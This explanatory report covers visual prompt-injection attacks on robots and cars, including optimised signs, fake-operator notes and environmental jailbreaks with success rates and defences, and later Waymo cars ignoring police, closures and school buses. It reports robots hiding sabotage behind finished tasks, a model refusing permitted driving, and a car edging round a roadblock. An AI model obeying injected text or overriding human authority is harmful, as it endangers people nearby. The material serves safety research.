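A false label can make a robot misidentify an object without commanding it to do anything. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) studies this problem in household robots. It cites earlier work in which CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, classified objects according to the handwritten labels on them. It also cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models whose accuracy fell by an average of 26% when the scene contained misleading text.

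### Signs that redirect drones and a small car

Burbano and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot touch the vehicle or break into its software but can put a readable sign in front of its camera. The attacker can try out images on the same model beforehand, and knows the task and the operator's standing instructions. The attacker then uses an automatic search to look for wording and an appearance that work across many views of the scene, because they can't know which frame the camera will capture.

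The team tried this on three tasks with digital images. In the landing task, a drone must choose between two rooftops, and a sign falsely labels the dangerous one as safe. In the driving task, a system called DriveLM answers a series of questions about a street photograph and then picks an action, while a sign tells the car to do something else. In the tracking task, a drone looks for a particular police car, and a civilian car is labeled with the police force's name.

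The signs worked against OpenAI's GPT-4o in 72.8% of landing images and 81.8% of driving images. For tracking, the paper's introduction gives a success rate of up to 95.5%, but its results table lists 92.0% for GPT-4o and 92.5% for InternVL2.5, a small open model.

Those rates come from the images the team used to design the signs. The table below shows how often the models gave the answer the attacker wanted on new images and in a test with a small robot car.

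| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

With GPT-4o, the signs worked almost as well on new images as on the old ones. InternVL2.5 chose the attacker's action in a third of the new driving scenes even when there was no sign, so the signs had less effect on it than the results suggest.

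For the robot car, the researchers parked a second small vehicle in its way, so the right command was to stop. They printed their signs on paper and photographed the scene with the car's camera, in different positions and lighting. In one example, GPT-4o's written reasoning identified the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision if the car moved forward, but the model still gave the command to proceed because the sign suggested "it is safe to move forward".

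Simple signs often failed. In two of the paper's examples, somebody held up an ordinary sign urging the car on while pedestrians were crossing, and GPT-4o correctly chose to stop. Changing only the colours of one of those signs made it work. But the choice of words mattered more than the look. When the team kept the well-chosen words but used plain lettering, the success rate with GPT-4o fell to 25.5% for landing, 66.2% for driving and 86.5% for tracking. A bystander with a marker pen and no chance to practise would probably do worse, because the team had also used a search to find the words.

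Only the driving and robot-car tests used actual commands. The tracking test, which had the highest result of the three digital tests, used a false label, and the landing test used a sign with a false claim about a roof. The difference matters for defence because a drone can check whether a roof is clear by looking at it, but a machine can't tell by looking whether the person holding a sign is authorised to direct traffic.

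Burbano and colleagues reject two easy remedies. The first is for a robot to accept instructions only from people it can authenticate, but that requires a fixed list of trusted people, which is available in a household but not on a public street. The second is for the robot to ignore all text in the scene, but it would then miss the signs that road workers hold up.

### Telling useful signs from misleading ones

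Every sign in *CHAI* was an attack, so a robot that ignored all written words would have scored perfectly. On a real street, that robot would drive past a "Road Closed" sign. Chang and colleagues focused their 2026 study on this problem, which they call trust boundary confusion.

Their opening example puts the words "TURN RIGHT" on three signs. The first directs a car round a roadblock, the second is irrelevant to the journey, and the third directs the car off a cliff. Since the text is identical, the researchers classify a sign by what happens if the machine follows it. A sign is helpful if following it leads to a safe plan, even one that overrides the user, and misleading if following it makes the machine depart from the user's order for no good reason or do something unsafe. They call obeying a misleading sign a "fail-open" error (a false acceptance) and ignoring a helpful one a "fail-closed"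 error (a false rejection).

The team tested the same scenes and user orders with both helpful and misleading texts. For a household robot, a helpful text might warn that the paint on a table is still wet, and a misleading one might tell the robot to drop what it is holding. The researchers tested 100 robot-planning cases drawn from 25 indoor scenes. They also tested 250 cases with picture-editing software, where a helpful text might be a copyright warning. In the basic test, they overlaid white text on a corner of the image, so the text looked little like a real sign.

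The researchers tested seven models. Most detected more than 80% of the overlaid text when asked to read it, but reading it seldom changed their plans. The table shows the error rates before and after the researchers added their own defence. The scores appear to come from the picture-editing cases, and the columns for ignored texts show 100% minus the published success rates.

| Model | Misleading text followed | Helpful text ignored | Misleading text followed, with defence | Helpful text ignored, with defence |
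|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 35.0% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 54.7% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 90.7% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.5% | 98.0% | 0.7% | 10.0% |
| InternVL3 | 3.0% | 95.0% | 2.3% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% | 62.0% |

Without a defence, five of the seven models ignored more than 90% of the helpful texts. Counting only successful attacks would have made GPT-5 and DeepSeek-VL look perfectly secure, when they were ignoring almost all text in the picture. Chang and colleagues found that in the robot-planning cases, most models followed misleading text more readily than helpful text.

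Making the text more prominent by putting a conspicuous warning in front of it didn't solve the problem. GPT-4o then followed helpful texts about 9 percentage points more often, but also misleading ones about 11 points more often.

The six existing defences in the study mostly blocked helpful text along with misleading text. With GPT-4o, a filter that removed every embedded instruction stopped all the misleading texts and all the helpful ones. Conventional text-recognition software cut the success rate of plain misleading text to 2%, but the picture editor then followed only 34% of the helpful texts. When a vision-language model transcribed the text instead, the editor followed 71% of the helpful texts. Image compression worked well against invisible, computed noise, but it also erased helpful signals that the researchers had encoded in the same way.

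Their own defence divides the work among three calls to a model:

1. An observer lists every piece of text and every symbol in the image, without deciding what to do about any of it.
2. A judge compares this list with the user's order and with safety rules for the setting, and labels the text helpful or misleading.
3. A planner follows the text if the judge called it helpful, and otherwise follows the user and disregards the text.

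Neither of the first two steps was enough alone. With only the observer, Gemini followed 36% of misleading texts, up from 5.5%, because the extra step drew its attention to them. With only the judge, Claude ignored all the texts, including the helpful ones. Together they reduced the share of misleading texts that models followed to an average of 2.5% across picture editing and robot planning, while most models kept following more than 95% of helpful texts. DeepSeek-VL was a clear exception.

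The researchers also ran demonstrations closer to real use. A user told a robot arm to put a toy rabbit in a box, but a handwritten note warned that the rabbit's paint was wet. GPT-4o without the defence ignored the note and planned the move, while the defended system raised an alert. In an edited street photograph, a billboard advertisement made the undefended model turn right against the user's order. In another, it drove past a "Road Closed" sign. The defended system got both right. These are individual examples, so they don't provide an error rate for driving.

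The defence is promising for slow robots but hard to use in a moving car, because its three model calls have to run one after another. If each took a second (an invented figure), a car at 30 mph would travel about 40 metres before it had a plan. The researchers suggest training smaller, faster models to do the observing and judging.

A more basic weakness is that the judge still has only the scene and its rules to work from. It can reject a "safe to land" sign on a roof full of people. A handwritten board saying that the road ahead has flooded is harder to assess, because the water may be round the corner and a fake board would look the same. The planner's all-or-nothing choice also suits a prohibition better than a detour. A robot sent to number 12 needs to keep that address as its destination while it follows a sign to the other pavement.

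Attackers can target the defence itself, because once the observer has transcribed a sign, the sign's words enter the judge's prompt as ordinary text and may influence its verdict. Text that falsely announced the end of the task remained a problem for this reason. The defence also still let through between 34% and 56% of misleading signals when the attack used noise computed with full access to the model. A bystander can't add such noise to a robot's camera feed, so this weakness matters more for picture-editing software than for robots.

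### Notes on a table and writing on a wall

In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested printed notes without optimising them for each model. They photographed a table with plastic fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a note, and asked a model to plan the movements of a robot arm. The correct plan always put a piece of fruit in the blue basket. They combined 20 hostile notes and one harmless note with three table layouts, three wordings of the order and three models. They ran each combination ten times, for 5,670 trials in all.

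The hostile notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. A note wishing the reader a nice day never changed the destination, and neither did notes that looked like ordinary workplace labels. Notes that claimed to come from an operator, a control system or a safety authority misdirected GPT-4o and Gemini in 57% to 80% of trials, depending on the order's wording.

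Gemini failed more often when the user spelled out the whole sorting rule (41.2%) than when the order named only a fruit and a basket (21.3%). Notes that proposed a different sorting rule never worked with the short orders, perhaps because those orders contained no rule to replace.

In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, so the models had read it and given it more weight than the user's order. Qwen3-VL did better mainly because its explanations usually didn't mention the note. The researchers warn that a more eye-catching note might remove this advantage. Ignoring notes may also be a disadvantage when a note is a real warning.

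They tried three simple defences. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene cut the attacks' success rate to 6.7% for GPT-4o and almost to zero for the other two. Asking the same model to check its plan in a separate call left a success rate of 4.1% for GPT-4o and 2.9% for Gemini. Blanking out all text before the image reached the model stopped every attack. None of the defences harmed performance on the sorting task, but sorting plastic fruit doesn't require reading. Blanking out text would also have hidden the wet-paint warning in Chang and colleagues' demonstration.

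Other attackers may use written commands to make a robot do something its safety training should make it refuse. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) call this an indirect environmental jailbreak in *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*. They digitally added text to walls, floors, tables or the camera lens in 544 views of simulated kitchens, bedrooms, living rooms and bathrooms. The 3,957 hostile instructions were for the robot to break things, hurt living creatures, invade privacy, waste resources or destroy itself.

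| Model | Harmful instructions that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 56% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 32% |
| GLM-4.5 | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 | 21% |

An automated judge, also GPT-4o, decided which attempts had succeeded. The text's position hardly mattered. Unrefined instructions succeeded 29% of the time as direct orders and 57% of the time as writing in the scene, so safety training seems to have covered typed requests better than text in the scene. However, Li and colleagues define this kind of jailbreak as one where the user has given no order, so the text didn't conflict with an existing order. A robot in the middle of a delivery might be harder to redirect.

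They also used text to stop robots from doing legitimate household jobs, which is closer to what people have done to robotaxis. Qwen3-VL's rate of successful plans fell from 60% to 14%, and GPT-4o's from 53% to 13%. Two existing safety guards gave limited protection against the harmful instructions. One guard cut the instructions' success rate from 75% to 52%, and the other cut it to 65%.

A robot is especially vulnerable if its design treats labels as orders. Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, simulated a wheeled robot that reads the label on an object and passes the words to a language model, which decides where the robot goes. He tested three kinds of hostile label on five models, 100 times each. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, followed all three every time, and so did a Gemma model with about 4 billion, so size was a poor guide to resistance. Two mid-sized models always resisted the bluntest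 label but always followed the other two. The sample is effectively smaller than the 100 repetitions suggest, because the models' settings made them give nearly the same answer each time they received the same label.

Dorzhiev also fed the robot synthetic speech through transcription software and found that a hostile spoken order could keep its meaning despite transcription errors. He used prepared recordings, so the result doesn't show how well shouting at a robot in traffic would work.

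### When several robots share a prompt

Some experimental systems use one language model to direct a team of robots. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) reports 252 simulations of kitchen robots directed by GPT-4o-mini, a small version of GPT-4o. In one set of tests, the robots had to put food in a fridge while a false hygiene notice told them to break a mug and an egg.

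The notice could affect robots that had not received it. When only the robot listed first in the shared prompt received the notice, its teammate carried out hostile actions in all five runs, but this never happened when only the robot listed last received it. The model writes the robots' actions in order, so a notice that appears early can influence everything after it.

In 13 of 30 runs with teams of two or three robots, the team broke the objects and also finished its job of putting the food away, so an operator who checked only whether the job was finished would have noticed nothing wrong.

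Giving each robot its own call to the model stopped the ordinary notice from spreading, though the robot that received it still obeyed. A more carefully written notice, which presented the damage as a way to protect the food, spread through the robots' shared memory and affected a teammate in one of five runs. Each condition had only five runs, so these percentages are rough.

Complicated sabotage was harder to cause. In tests with a single robot, text placed among its observations led it to complete an average of 63% of the hostile goal when the goal was to break two objects, but only 15% when the goal required four steps in the right order. A bystander who wants a machine to stop or turn would need only one step.

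### How far this reaches machines on the street

The strongest evidence that written commands can hijack robots comes from laboratories. Nagaraja and colleagues inserted text into the robots' list of observations without using a camera, so they describe their success rates as an upper bound. Li and colleagues and Chang and colleagues mostly added text to digital images, which avolds glare, distance and bad handwriting. Samarakoon and colleagues photographed real notes, but no robot carried out the resulting plans. A table in the 2026 survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* lists the environmental jailbreaks as tested only in simulation and *CHAI* as tested in both simulation and physical scenes.

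Waymo's robotaxis use a vision-language model for rare scenes, but a separate layer checks each path before the car follows it. If that layer works as intended, a sign telling the car to drive through a pedestrian should fail. The layer might still allow an unnecessary stop or detour, because neither has to involve a collision. A written command therefore seems more likely to delay a Waymo than to make it hit someone, though no published test of Waymo's system confirms this.

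Language models have had different amounts of control in other vehicles. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) describes three earlier systems. Talk2Drive turns a passenger's spoken request into settings for an existing driving system. DriveVLM proposes driving decisions and a rough path, which a conventional planner refines. Wayve's LINGO-2 is a vision-language-action model, which produces driving actions as well as text, and the company tested it on public roads. A misleading sign could affect the steering most directly in a system like LINGO-2. These examples don't show how many vehicles in commercial service work this way.

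For general-purpose robots, Chang and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 as an example of the approach. The situation is less clear for pavement delivery robots. If Starship's rule of stopping for anything in front of the robot runs separately from any language model, no sign can override it. None of the incidents with robotaxis and delivery robots described so far involved a written command to a language model.

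The age of the tested models is another reason for caution. Four of the robot studies above used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and a fifth used a smaller version of it. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (October 2026), a study of safety filters for household robots, still used GPT-4o as a planner. By then, Ramabadran and colleagues had let much newer models drive a real Toyota Corolla round a 127-metre course of cones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the finish on its second attempt, 4 minutes and 44 seconds after its first command. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 45% of the way, and two other models hardly got past the start. General-purpose models were clearly not ready for traffic, but a year earlier it would have seemed odd even to ask whether they were.

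Newer models have done badly in some related tests. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 models, including Gemini 3 Flash, on wearable-camera images with misleading text added. Requests for directions and questions about safety were among the easiest to hijack. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 language models as software agents in 41,824 attack runs and found that greater capability alone did not make a model resistant. The models rarely refused explicitly. Although software agents don't steer cars, they have the same difficulty with instructions from strangers.

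A model's general tendency to refuse is not a dependable safeguard either. Ramabadran and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-6 Astra refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions to a robot arm. In their own trials, the same model refused to drive in an empty car park until they had repeatedly rewritten the prompt.

Ramabadran and colleagues have released their driving software, prompts and course map, so another team could run a better test. The team could put pairs of signs on a similar course, one marking a real obstruction and the other placed as a prank, and count how often current models obey each kind.

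## Human signals that machines must obey, and how they have failed to

A police officer standing in a junction can hold back cars that have a green light and wave others through a red one. A driverless car that treats the officer as an ordinary pedestrian is breaking the law, and may drive into the traffic the officer has released. In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly disregarded officers, lane closures and school buses, even though nobody had tricked them.

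### Who may direct traffic

Several kinds of people have some claim on a driver's obedience. The details vary by country and state, but the usual pattern is this:

| Person | Usual signals | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Police officer | Raised palm, beckoning arm, whistle, torch, patrol car's lights | Orders override lights and signs |
| Firefighter at an emergency | Hand signals, a fire engine parked across the lane | Often the same power at the scene |
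| Flagger at roadworks | A paddle with STOP on one side and SLOW on the other, sometimes a flag | Drivers must obey in the work zone |
| School crossing guard | A hand-held stop sign and a bright vest | Drivers must stop for the crossing |
| School bus driver | Flashing red lights and an extended stop arm | Drivers must stop and stay stopped |
| Member of the public | Waving, shouting, a flare or warning triangle | No general power to give orders, but may be warning of real danger |

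Many American states base their traffic laws on the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model law that requires drivers to obey official signs and lights unless a police officer directs otherwise. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, explicitly ranks an authorised official's instructions above lights, signs, road markings and the ordinary traffic rules.

The convention also recommends standard gestures. A raised arm means that all drivers must stop, except those who can no longer do so safely. Arms stretched out sideways mean that drivers must stop if their path would cross the line of the arms. Police officers' gestures vary more in the United States, so a car there can't rely on matching a few fixed poses.

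Driverless cars must also obey objects that direct traffic. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about school buses, defines traffic control devices broadly enough to include signs, lights, lane markings, the cones and barriers that channel traffic, and the equipment on a school bus. A car therefore has to follow a cone or a stop arm even when nobody is standing beside it.

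Ordinary people are harder to place in this ranking. After a crash, a motorist may run up the road waving a torch, and during a power cut a passer-by may start directing cars at a junction. Hogan points out that when traffic lights fail or a fallen tree blocks the road, drivers nod and wave to settle who goes first. These people usually have no legal authority, but they often have information that the car lacks. A car should slow down for the motorist with the torch, whether or not he has the right to stop it, because his waving is evidence of danger ahead.

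### From a raised hand to a decision

To obey an officer at a junction, a car has to get five things right:

1. It detects the person. This is the easiest part for a robotaxi, whose cameras and lidar are built to find people in the road, though an officer may be half hidden behind a patrol car.
2. It recognises the person's role. A uniform helps, but so do a paddle, a parked patrol car and the person's position in the middle of the junction, where pedestrians rarely stand for long.
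3. It reads the gesture. One frame may show the same raised hand whether the officer is ordering a stop or is halfway through a beckoning wave, so the software has to follow the movement over time.
4. It decides whether the gesture is meant for it. An officer may hold back one lane with the left hand while beckoning another with the right. The direction of the officer's body, face and arm all matter.
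5. It remembers the order. An officer who has stopped a line of cars often turns away to deal with other traffic, and a passing lorry may block the view. The order still stands.

Errors at each step add up. If a car got each of the five steps right 98% of the time (an invented figure), and the errors were independent, it would handle only about 90% of encounters correctly. It then has to give the order enough weight against its other goals, such as keeping out of the way or avoiding an obstacle. Several of Waymo's failures happened at that point.

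Research on hand signals has concentrated on recognizing the gesture, using small and often staged datasets. For *Traffic Control Gesture Recognition for Autonomous Vehicles*, Wiederer, Bouazizi and colleagues (2020) recorded actors as moving three-dimensional skeletons in 250 sequences of 16 to 90 seconds, about one to six hours in total. The skeletons leave out the uniform and the traffic, so software trained on them alone learns what a gesture looks like but not who is making it or whom it is meant for.

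General-purpose models did badly without special training. Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, tested vision-language models on acted gestures and on gestures filmed in real traffic. They used the F1 score, which penalises both missed gestures and false ones and has a maximum of 1. The models scored between 0.14 and 0.39, against 0.70 for a baseline that used experts' descriptions of the same gestures. Newer models may well do better.

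Neither result measures how accurately a robotaxi reads gestures. Waymo has far more footage of real officers than any of these researchers, and its software can use lidar as well as video. Even a robotaxi company's own accuracy figure would cover only one of the five steps, and the failure that led to Waymo's recall seems to have happened at a later step.

### The officer who disappeared from view

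According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), which carried a Reuters report, a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, then something temporarily obstructed the officer and a collision resulted. On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed a recall to improve how its cars respond to manual traffic control, in which a person directs traffic with signals that override the lights.

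NHTSA published its notice a few days later. According to a Chinese news report, 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a car that had stopped for an officer's hand signals might not stay stopped, and could cause a crash if it entered the junction without permission. The recall covered all 4,488 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems and software from before 17 September 2026.

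In a recall, a manufacturer formally reports a safety defect and its remedy. Here the remedy was new software, so no car had to go to a garage. Waymo finished installing it on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall. The September cut-off suggests that cars started receiving the new software in the middle of that month. If so, updating the whole fleet took about seven weeks, during which some cars still carried passengers with the old version.

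To stop at all, the car must have detected the officer and recognized the gesture, which are the parts that look difficult. It then failed to treat the order as still in force, possibly because the software linked the order too closely to its current view of the officer. Many vision systems drop an object a few seconds after losing sight of it, which is reasonable for a pedestrian who has walked away but dangerous for an officer hidden behind a bus.

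How long should a car wait? Suppose that officers hold a line of traffic for 40 seconds on average, and are equally likely to release it at any moment (more invented figures). If a bus hides the officer for *t* seconds, the chance that the order still stands is

*P* = e^(−*t*/40).

After four seconds, that chance is still about 90%, so the car should stay where it is. If setting off while the order still stands is 99 times as bad as waiting needlessly, then by the rule in the opening section the car should wait until *P* falls below 1%, which takes about three minutes.

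Three minutes is a long time to wait at a junction if the officer has driven away. The calculation is also too simple, because blocking a junction does more harm as the queue grows. The car can get better evidence than a timer provides by checking whether neighbouring cars in the same lane have started to move, whether the officer reappears, and whether cross traffic has begun to obey the lights again. It can also contact a remote agent, who should be able to recognise that the officer has gone. It shouldn't treat a blocked view as permission to drive.

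### Trying to pass the highway patrol

On 6 November, the day Waymo completed that update, one of its cars tried to get past a police roadblock on Interstate 280, just south of San Francisco. The California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break, in which officers slow or stop all traffic behind their patrol cars so that a crew can clear the road ahead. According to Hogan, a patrol car usually joins the freeway with its lights on and zigzags slowly across every lane, and drivers are supposed to stay behind it.

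Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that officers had closed lanes to clear debris. The Waymo came up to the line of waiting cars and tried to get round it by edging towards an opening near the patrol cars. Rivers adds that it briefly drove onto the shoulder. Several officers moved their cars to stop it, and one swerved into the gap it was heading for. The Waymo then rejoined the queue. The highway patrol said it had no contact with Waymo about the incident, before or afterwards.

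The officers in this account gave the order through the position and movement of their patrol cars, without raising a hand or holding up a sign. A driver new to California might not have known the manoeuvre either. Hogan was confused the first time but slowed down anyway, because a police car swerving across the road with its lights on probably means that nobody should overtake. A Waymo apparently couldn't infer this, though most drivers can without having learned a specific rule.

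The officers on Interstate 280 had enough cars to close the gap, but Hogan has seen a single trooper control six lanes. If a robotaxi got past that trooper, it could reach people working on a stretch of road they believed was empty of traffic.

A similar failure may have happened in Phoenix two weeks later. The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Robotaxi Crosses Police Tape at Phoenix Crash Scene, Prompting Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo drove through police tape into a crash investigation on a Friday night. The Phoenix Focal is a small local site, and its report needs more confirmation than accounts of the Interstate 280 incident, which passengers filmed and the highway patrol confirmed.

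### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars have driven into closed freeway lanes again and again, including after the company had changed its software to prevent it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six events in Phoenix in which cars passed ramp closure signs and entered planned roadworks | Limits on freeway driving until Waymo improved the response to closures |
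| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction | New limits, then a recall and a software update in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | |
| 9 November | Three more | California's freeway ban on 11 November |

The June recall covered all 3,871 Waymo cars capable of driving on freeways without a driver. Waymo's report to NHTSA says that a car might enter a construction zone at speed because it failed to recognise the zone, or because of "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". A car with the second fault could detect every cone correctly and still drive between them if its software ranked something in its own lane as more dangerous. Better cone recognition would not correct that fault, because the software must also treat closed lanes as unavailable for avoiding other hazards.

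The update was meant to deal with both faults. The cars were supposed to recognise roadworks better, slow down near them, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and respond better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned roadworks in advance and to let remote agents do more to help a car that had driven into them. In a public statement quoted by Quartz (2026), the company called the matter "an area of improvement". It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and all the affected cars had the new software by 29 June.

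The incidents resumed a little over three months later, with eight in October and early November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. These entries are probably among the eight. According to Rivers, Waymo's recall documents record no collisions or injuries in any of the eleven incidents.

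On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, changed Waymo's permit to bar its cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited both the Route 101 closure and the traffic break. The restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

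The ban became public on 17 November, and Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere. The affected areas were the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second time that year that safety problems had halted the company's freeway rides in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

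Waymo filed a separate recall for closed lanes on the same day as the one for hand signals. In late November it was still working on a permanent remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. This removes the danger on freeways but may create a conflict on other roads. Hogan asks what happens if police divert a robotaxi onto a highway it isn't allowed to use. In California, the car would have to disobey either the officer or its permit.

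### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. Waymo's cars would stop but then set off too soon. In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo traces this to the features that keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles, which include school buses.

In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The updated software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The features involved had existed before the update without causing this behaviour, so testing them only once would not have been enough.

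The first known case occurred on 22 September 2025, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a school bus with its stop arm out. Waymo found the fault in October and installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

NHTSA had begun investigating after the media reported a more complicated case. A Waymo came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus, crossed in front of it and turned left round it, passing close to children who were getting off. It drove past both the stop arm on the bus's left side and a second arm that extends from the front bumper to keep children out of the driver's blind spot.

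The school district in Austin, Texas, which had documented 19 incidents, wasn't satisfied with the correction. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that five more took place in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district asked the company to stop driving near schools while children were arriving and leaving. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district told Waymo that the updates were "clearly not working as intended" and described a car that moved off while a student was still in the road.

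Waymo installed the update over 12 days, so some of the November incidents could have involved cars that didn't have it yet. That delay is less likely to explain later incidents. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall worked, covering nearly 3,000 vehicles. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after the date on which Waymo said it had installed the remedy.

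Waymo may have fixed the fault it found, and its cars may pass buses for other reasons too. The recall concerned cars that stopped and then left, but the car from the side street may never have recognised that it had to stop. A software update is only a proposed solution until someone has counted the failures that follow it. Waymo's cars also entered closed lanes even after two rounds of changes.

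### Waymo's safety record and its reply

Waymo has responded to these failures partly by arguing that its cars seldom hurt anyone. Rivers cites the company's claim that they are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Responding to the school-bus incidents in December 2025, the company said that it had one-twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians as human drivers do, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Waymo added that high standards also meant recognising where its cars' behaviour should improve.

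Waymo said it believed the November 2025 update had made its cars better around school buses than human drivers, who also pass stopped buses illegally. It said it was working with California officials to resume freeway service, and had restricted service in the other areas to "evaluate our performance".

The crash figures are a strong argument for the cars in general, but they are much less useful for judging whether the cars obey people, because on most miles the cars meet no officer, flagger or school bus. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, so the eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November amount to roughly one for every 2.6 million miles. The failure rate per closed lane could still be high. If the cars met only 80 closed lanes in that time (an invented figure), they drove into one in ten of them.

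In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA told Waymo to state how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. That missing figure would let anyone compare the cars properly with human drivers. Counts of encounters with officers' hand signals and closed lanes would be more informative than another comparison of crashes per mile.

An absence of collisions is also weaker evidence of safety here than elsewhere. A car that drives into an empty work zone hits nobody, but an hour later it may meet a worker stepping out from behind a truck. Waymo argues in its school-bus filing that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That ability lowers the risk, but the stop arm exists so that a child's life doesn't depend on it. In a serious failure in January 2026, one of the company's cars struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and two federal agencies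 opened investigations.

### What more suspicion would cost

Every failure in this section was a false rejection, in which a car failed to obey a genuine signal. If the cars required more evidence before obeying people, signs and cones, they might be harder to trap with cones, but they would also reject more genuine signals.

The harm would be great mainly because genuine signals are much more common than false ones, at least from people standing in junctions. Suppose that 1,000 people signal to a fleet, 990 with good reason and 10 as a prank. The figures below are invented too.

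| | Trusting car | Suspicious car |
|---|---|---|
| Share of genuine signals obeyed | 98% | 90% |
| Share of pranks obeyed | 90% | 20% |
| Genuine signals ignored | 20 | 99 |
| Pranks obeyed | 9 | 2 |

The suspicious car is much better at spotting pranks and avoids seven of them, but it also ignores 79 more genuine signals. Since ignoring an officer can kill somebody and obeying a prankster usually wastes a few minutes, the suspicious car is a much worse choice. It would make more sense where pranks were common, or for signals that could do more harm if false, such as a wave through a red light.

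Some defences against pranks would have made the recorded failures worse. An operator might program its cars to obey an officer only while the uniform is in view, so that impostors can't give an order and walk off. The cars would then stop following the order whenever a bus passed in front of the officer, which is close to the defect that led to Waymo's recent recall.

Operators could also give cars a list of planned roadworks, but like a map of stop signs, it should only ever add caution. The Phoenix closures in April were all planned, so an up-to-date list should have alerted a car to them even after it missed the signs. A car should still obey cones that aren't on the list, because crews also close lanes at short notice after a crash or a burst pipe.

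The hardest case is a car that somebody has boxed in, as the man in Denver did. The obvious countermeasure, making cars try harder to find a way out, could also make them try to get around police who are blocking the road. When highway patrol vehicles blocked its lanes on Interstate 280, a Waymo started looking for a way out.

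## Telling a false signal from a legitimate one

How much evidence a machine needs before it obeys a signal should depend on what the signal tells it to do. Obeying a false order to stop usually delays it by a few minutes, but obeying a false order to drive through a red light can kill someone.

### Why stopping needs so little proof

Under the rule from the opening section, a machine should obey a signal when *p*, the probability that it is legitimate, exceeds *A*/(*A* + *R*), where *A* is the harm from a false acceptance and *R* the harm from a false rejection. The harms below are invented, like the other figures in this section's worked examples, and only their ratio affects the threshold.

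| Order | *A* | *R* | Obey when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Drive through a red light | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| Drive through a red light to let an ambulance past | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| Stay stopped while somebody attacks the passenger | 50 | 100 | 33% |

With a 1% threshold, a car should ignore a cone or a raised hand only if the signal is at least 99% likely to be false. A prankster can therefore stop the car with an unconvincing fake, as long as the car can't rule it out. To send the same car through a red light, he would need a signal that seemed 99% likely to be legitimate. People have stopped robotaxis with cones, a T-shirt and their own bodies, but none of the incidents described so far involved a bystander waving one through a red light. Few people have a reason to try, so this isn't strong evidence that the cars would stay stopped.

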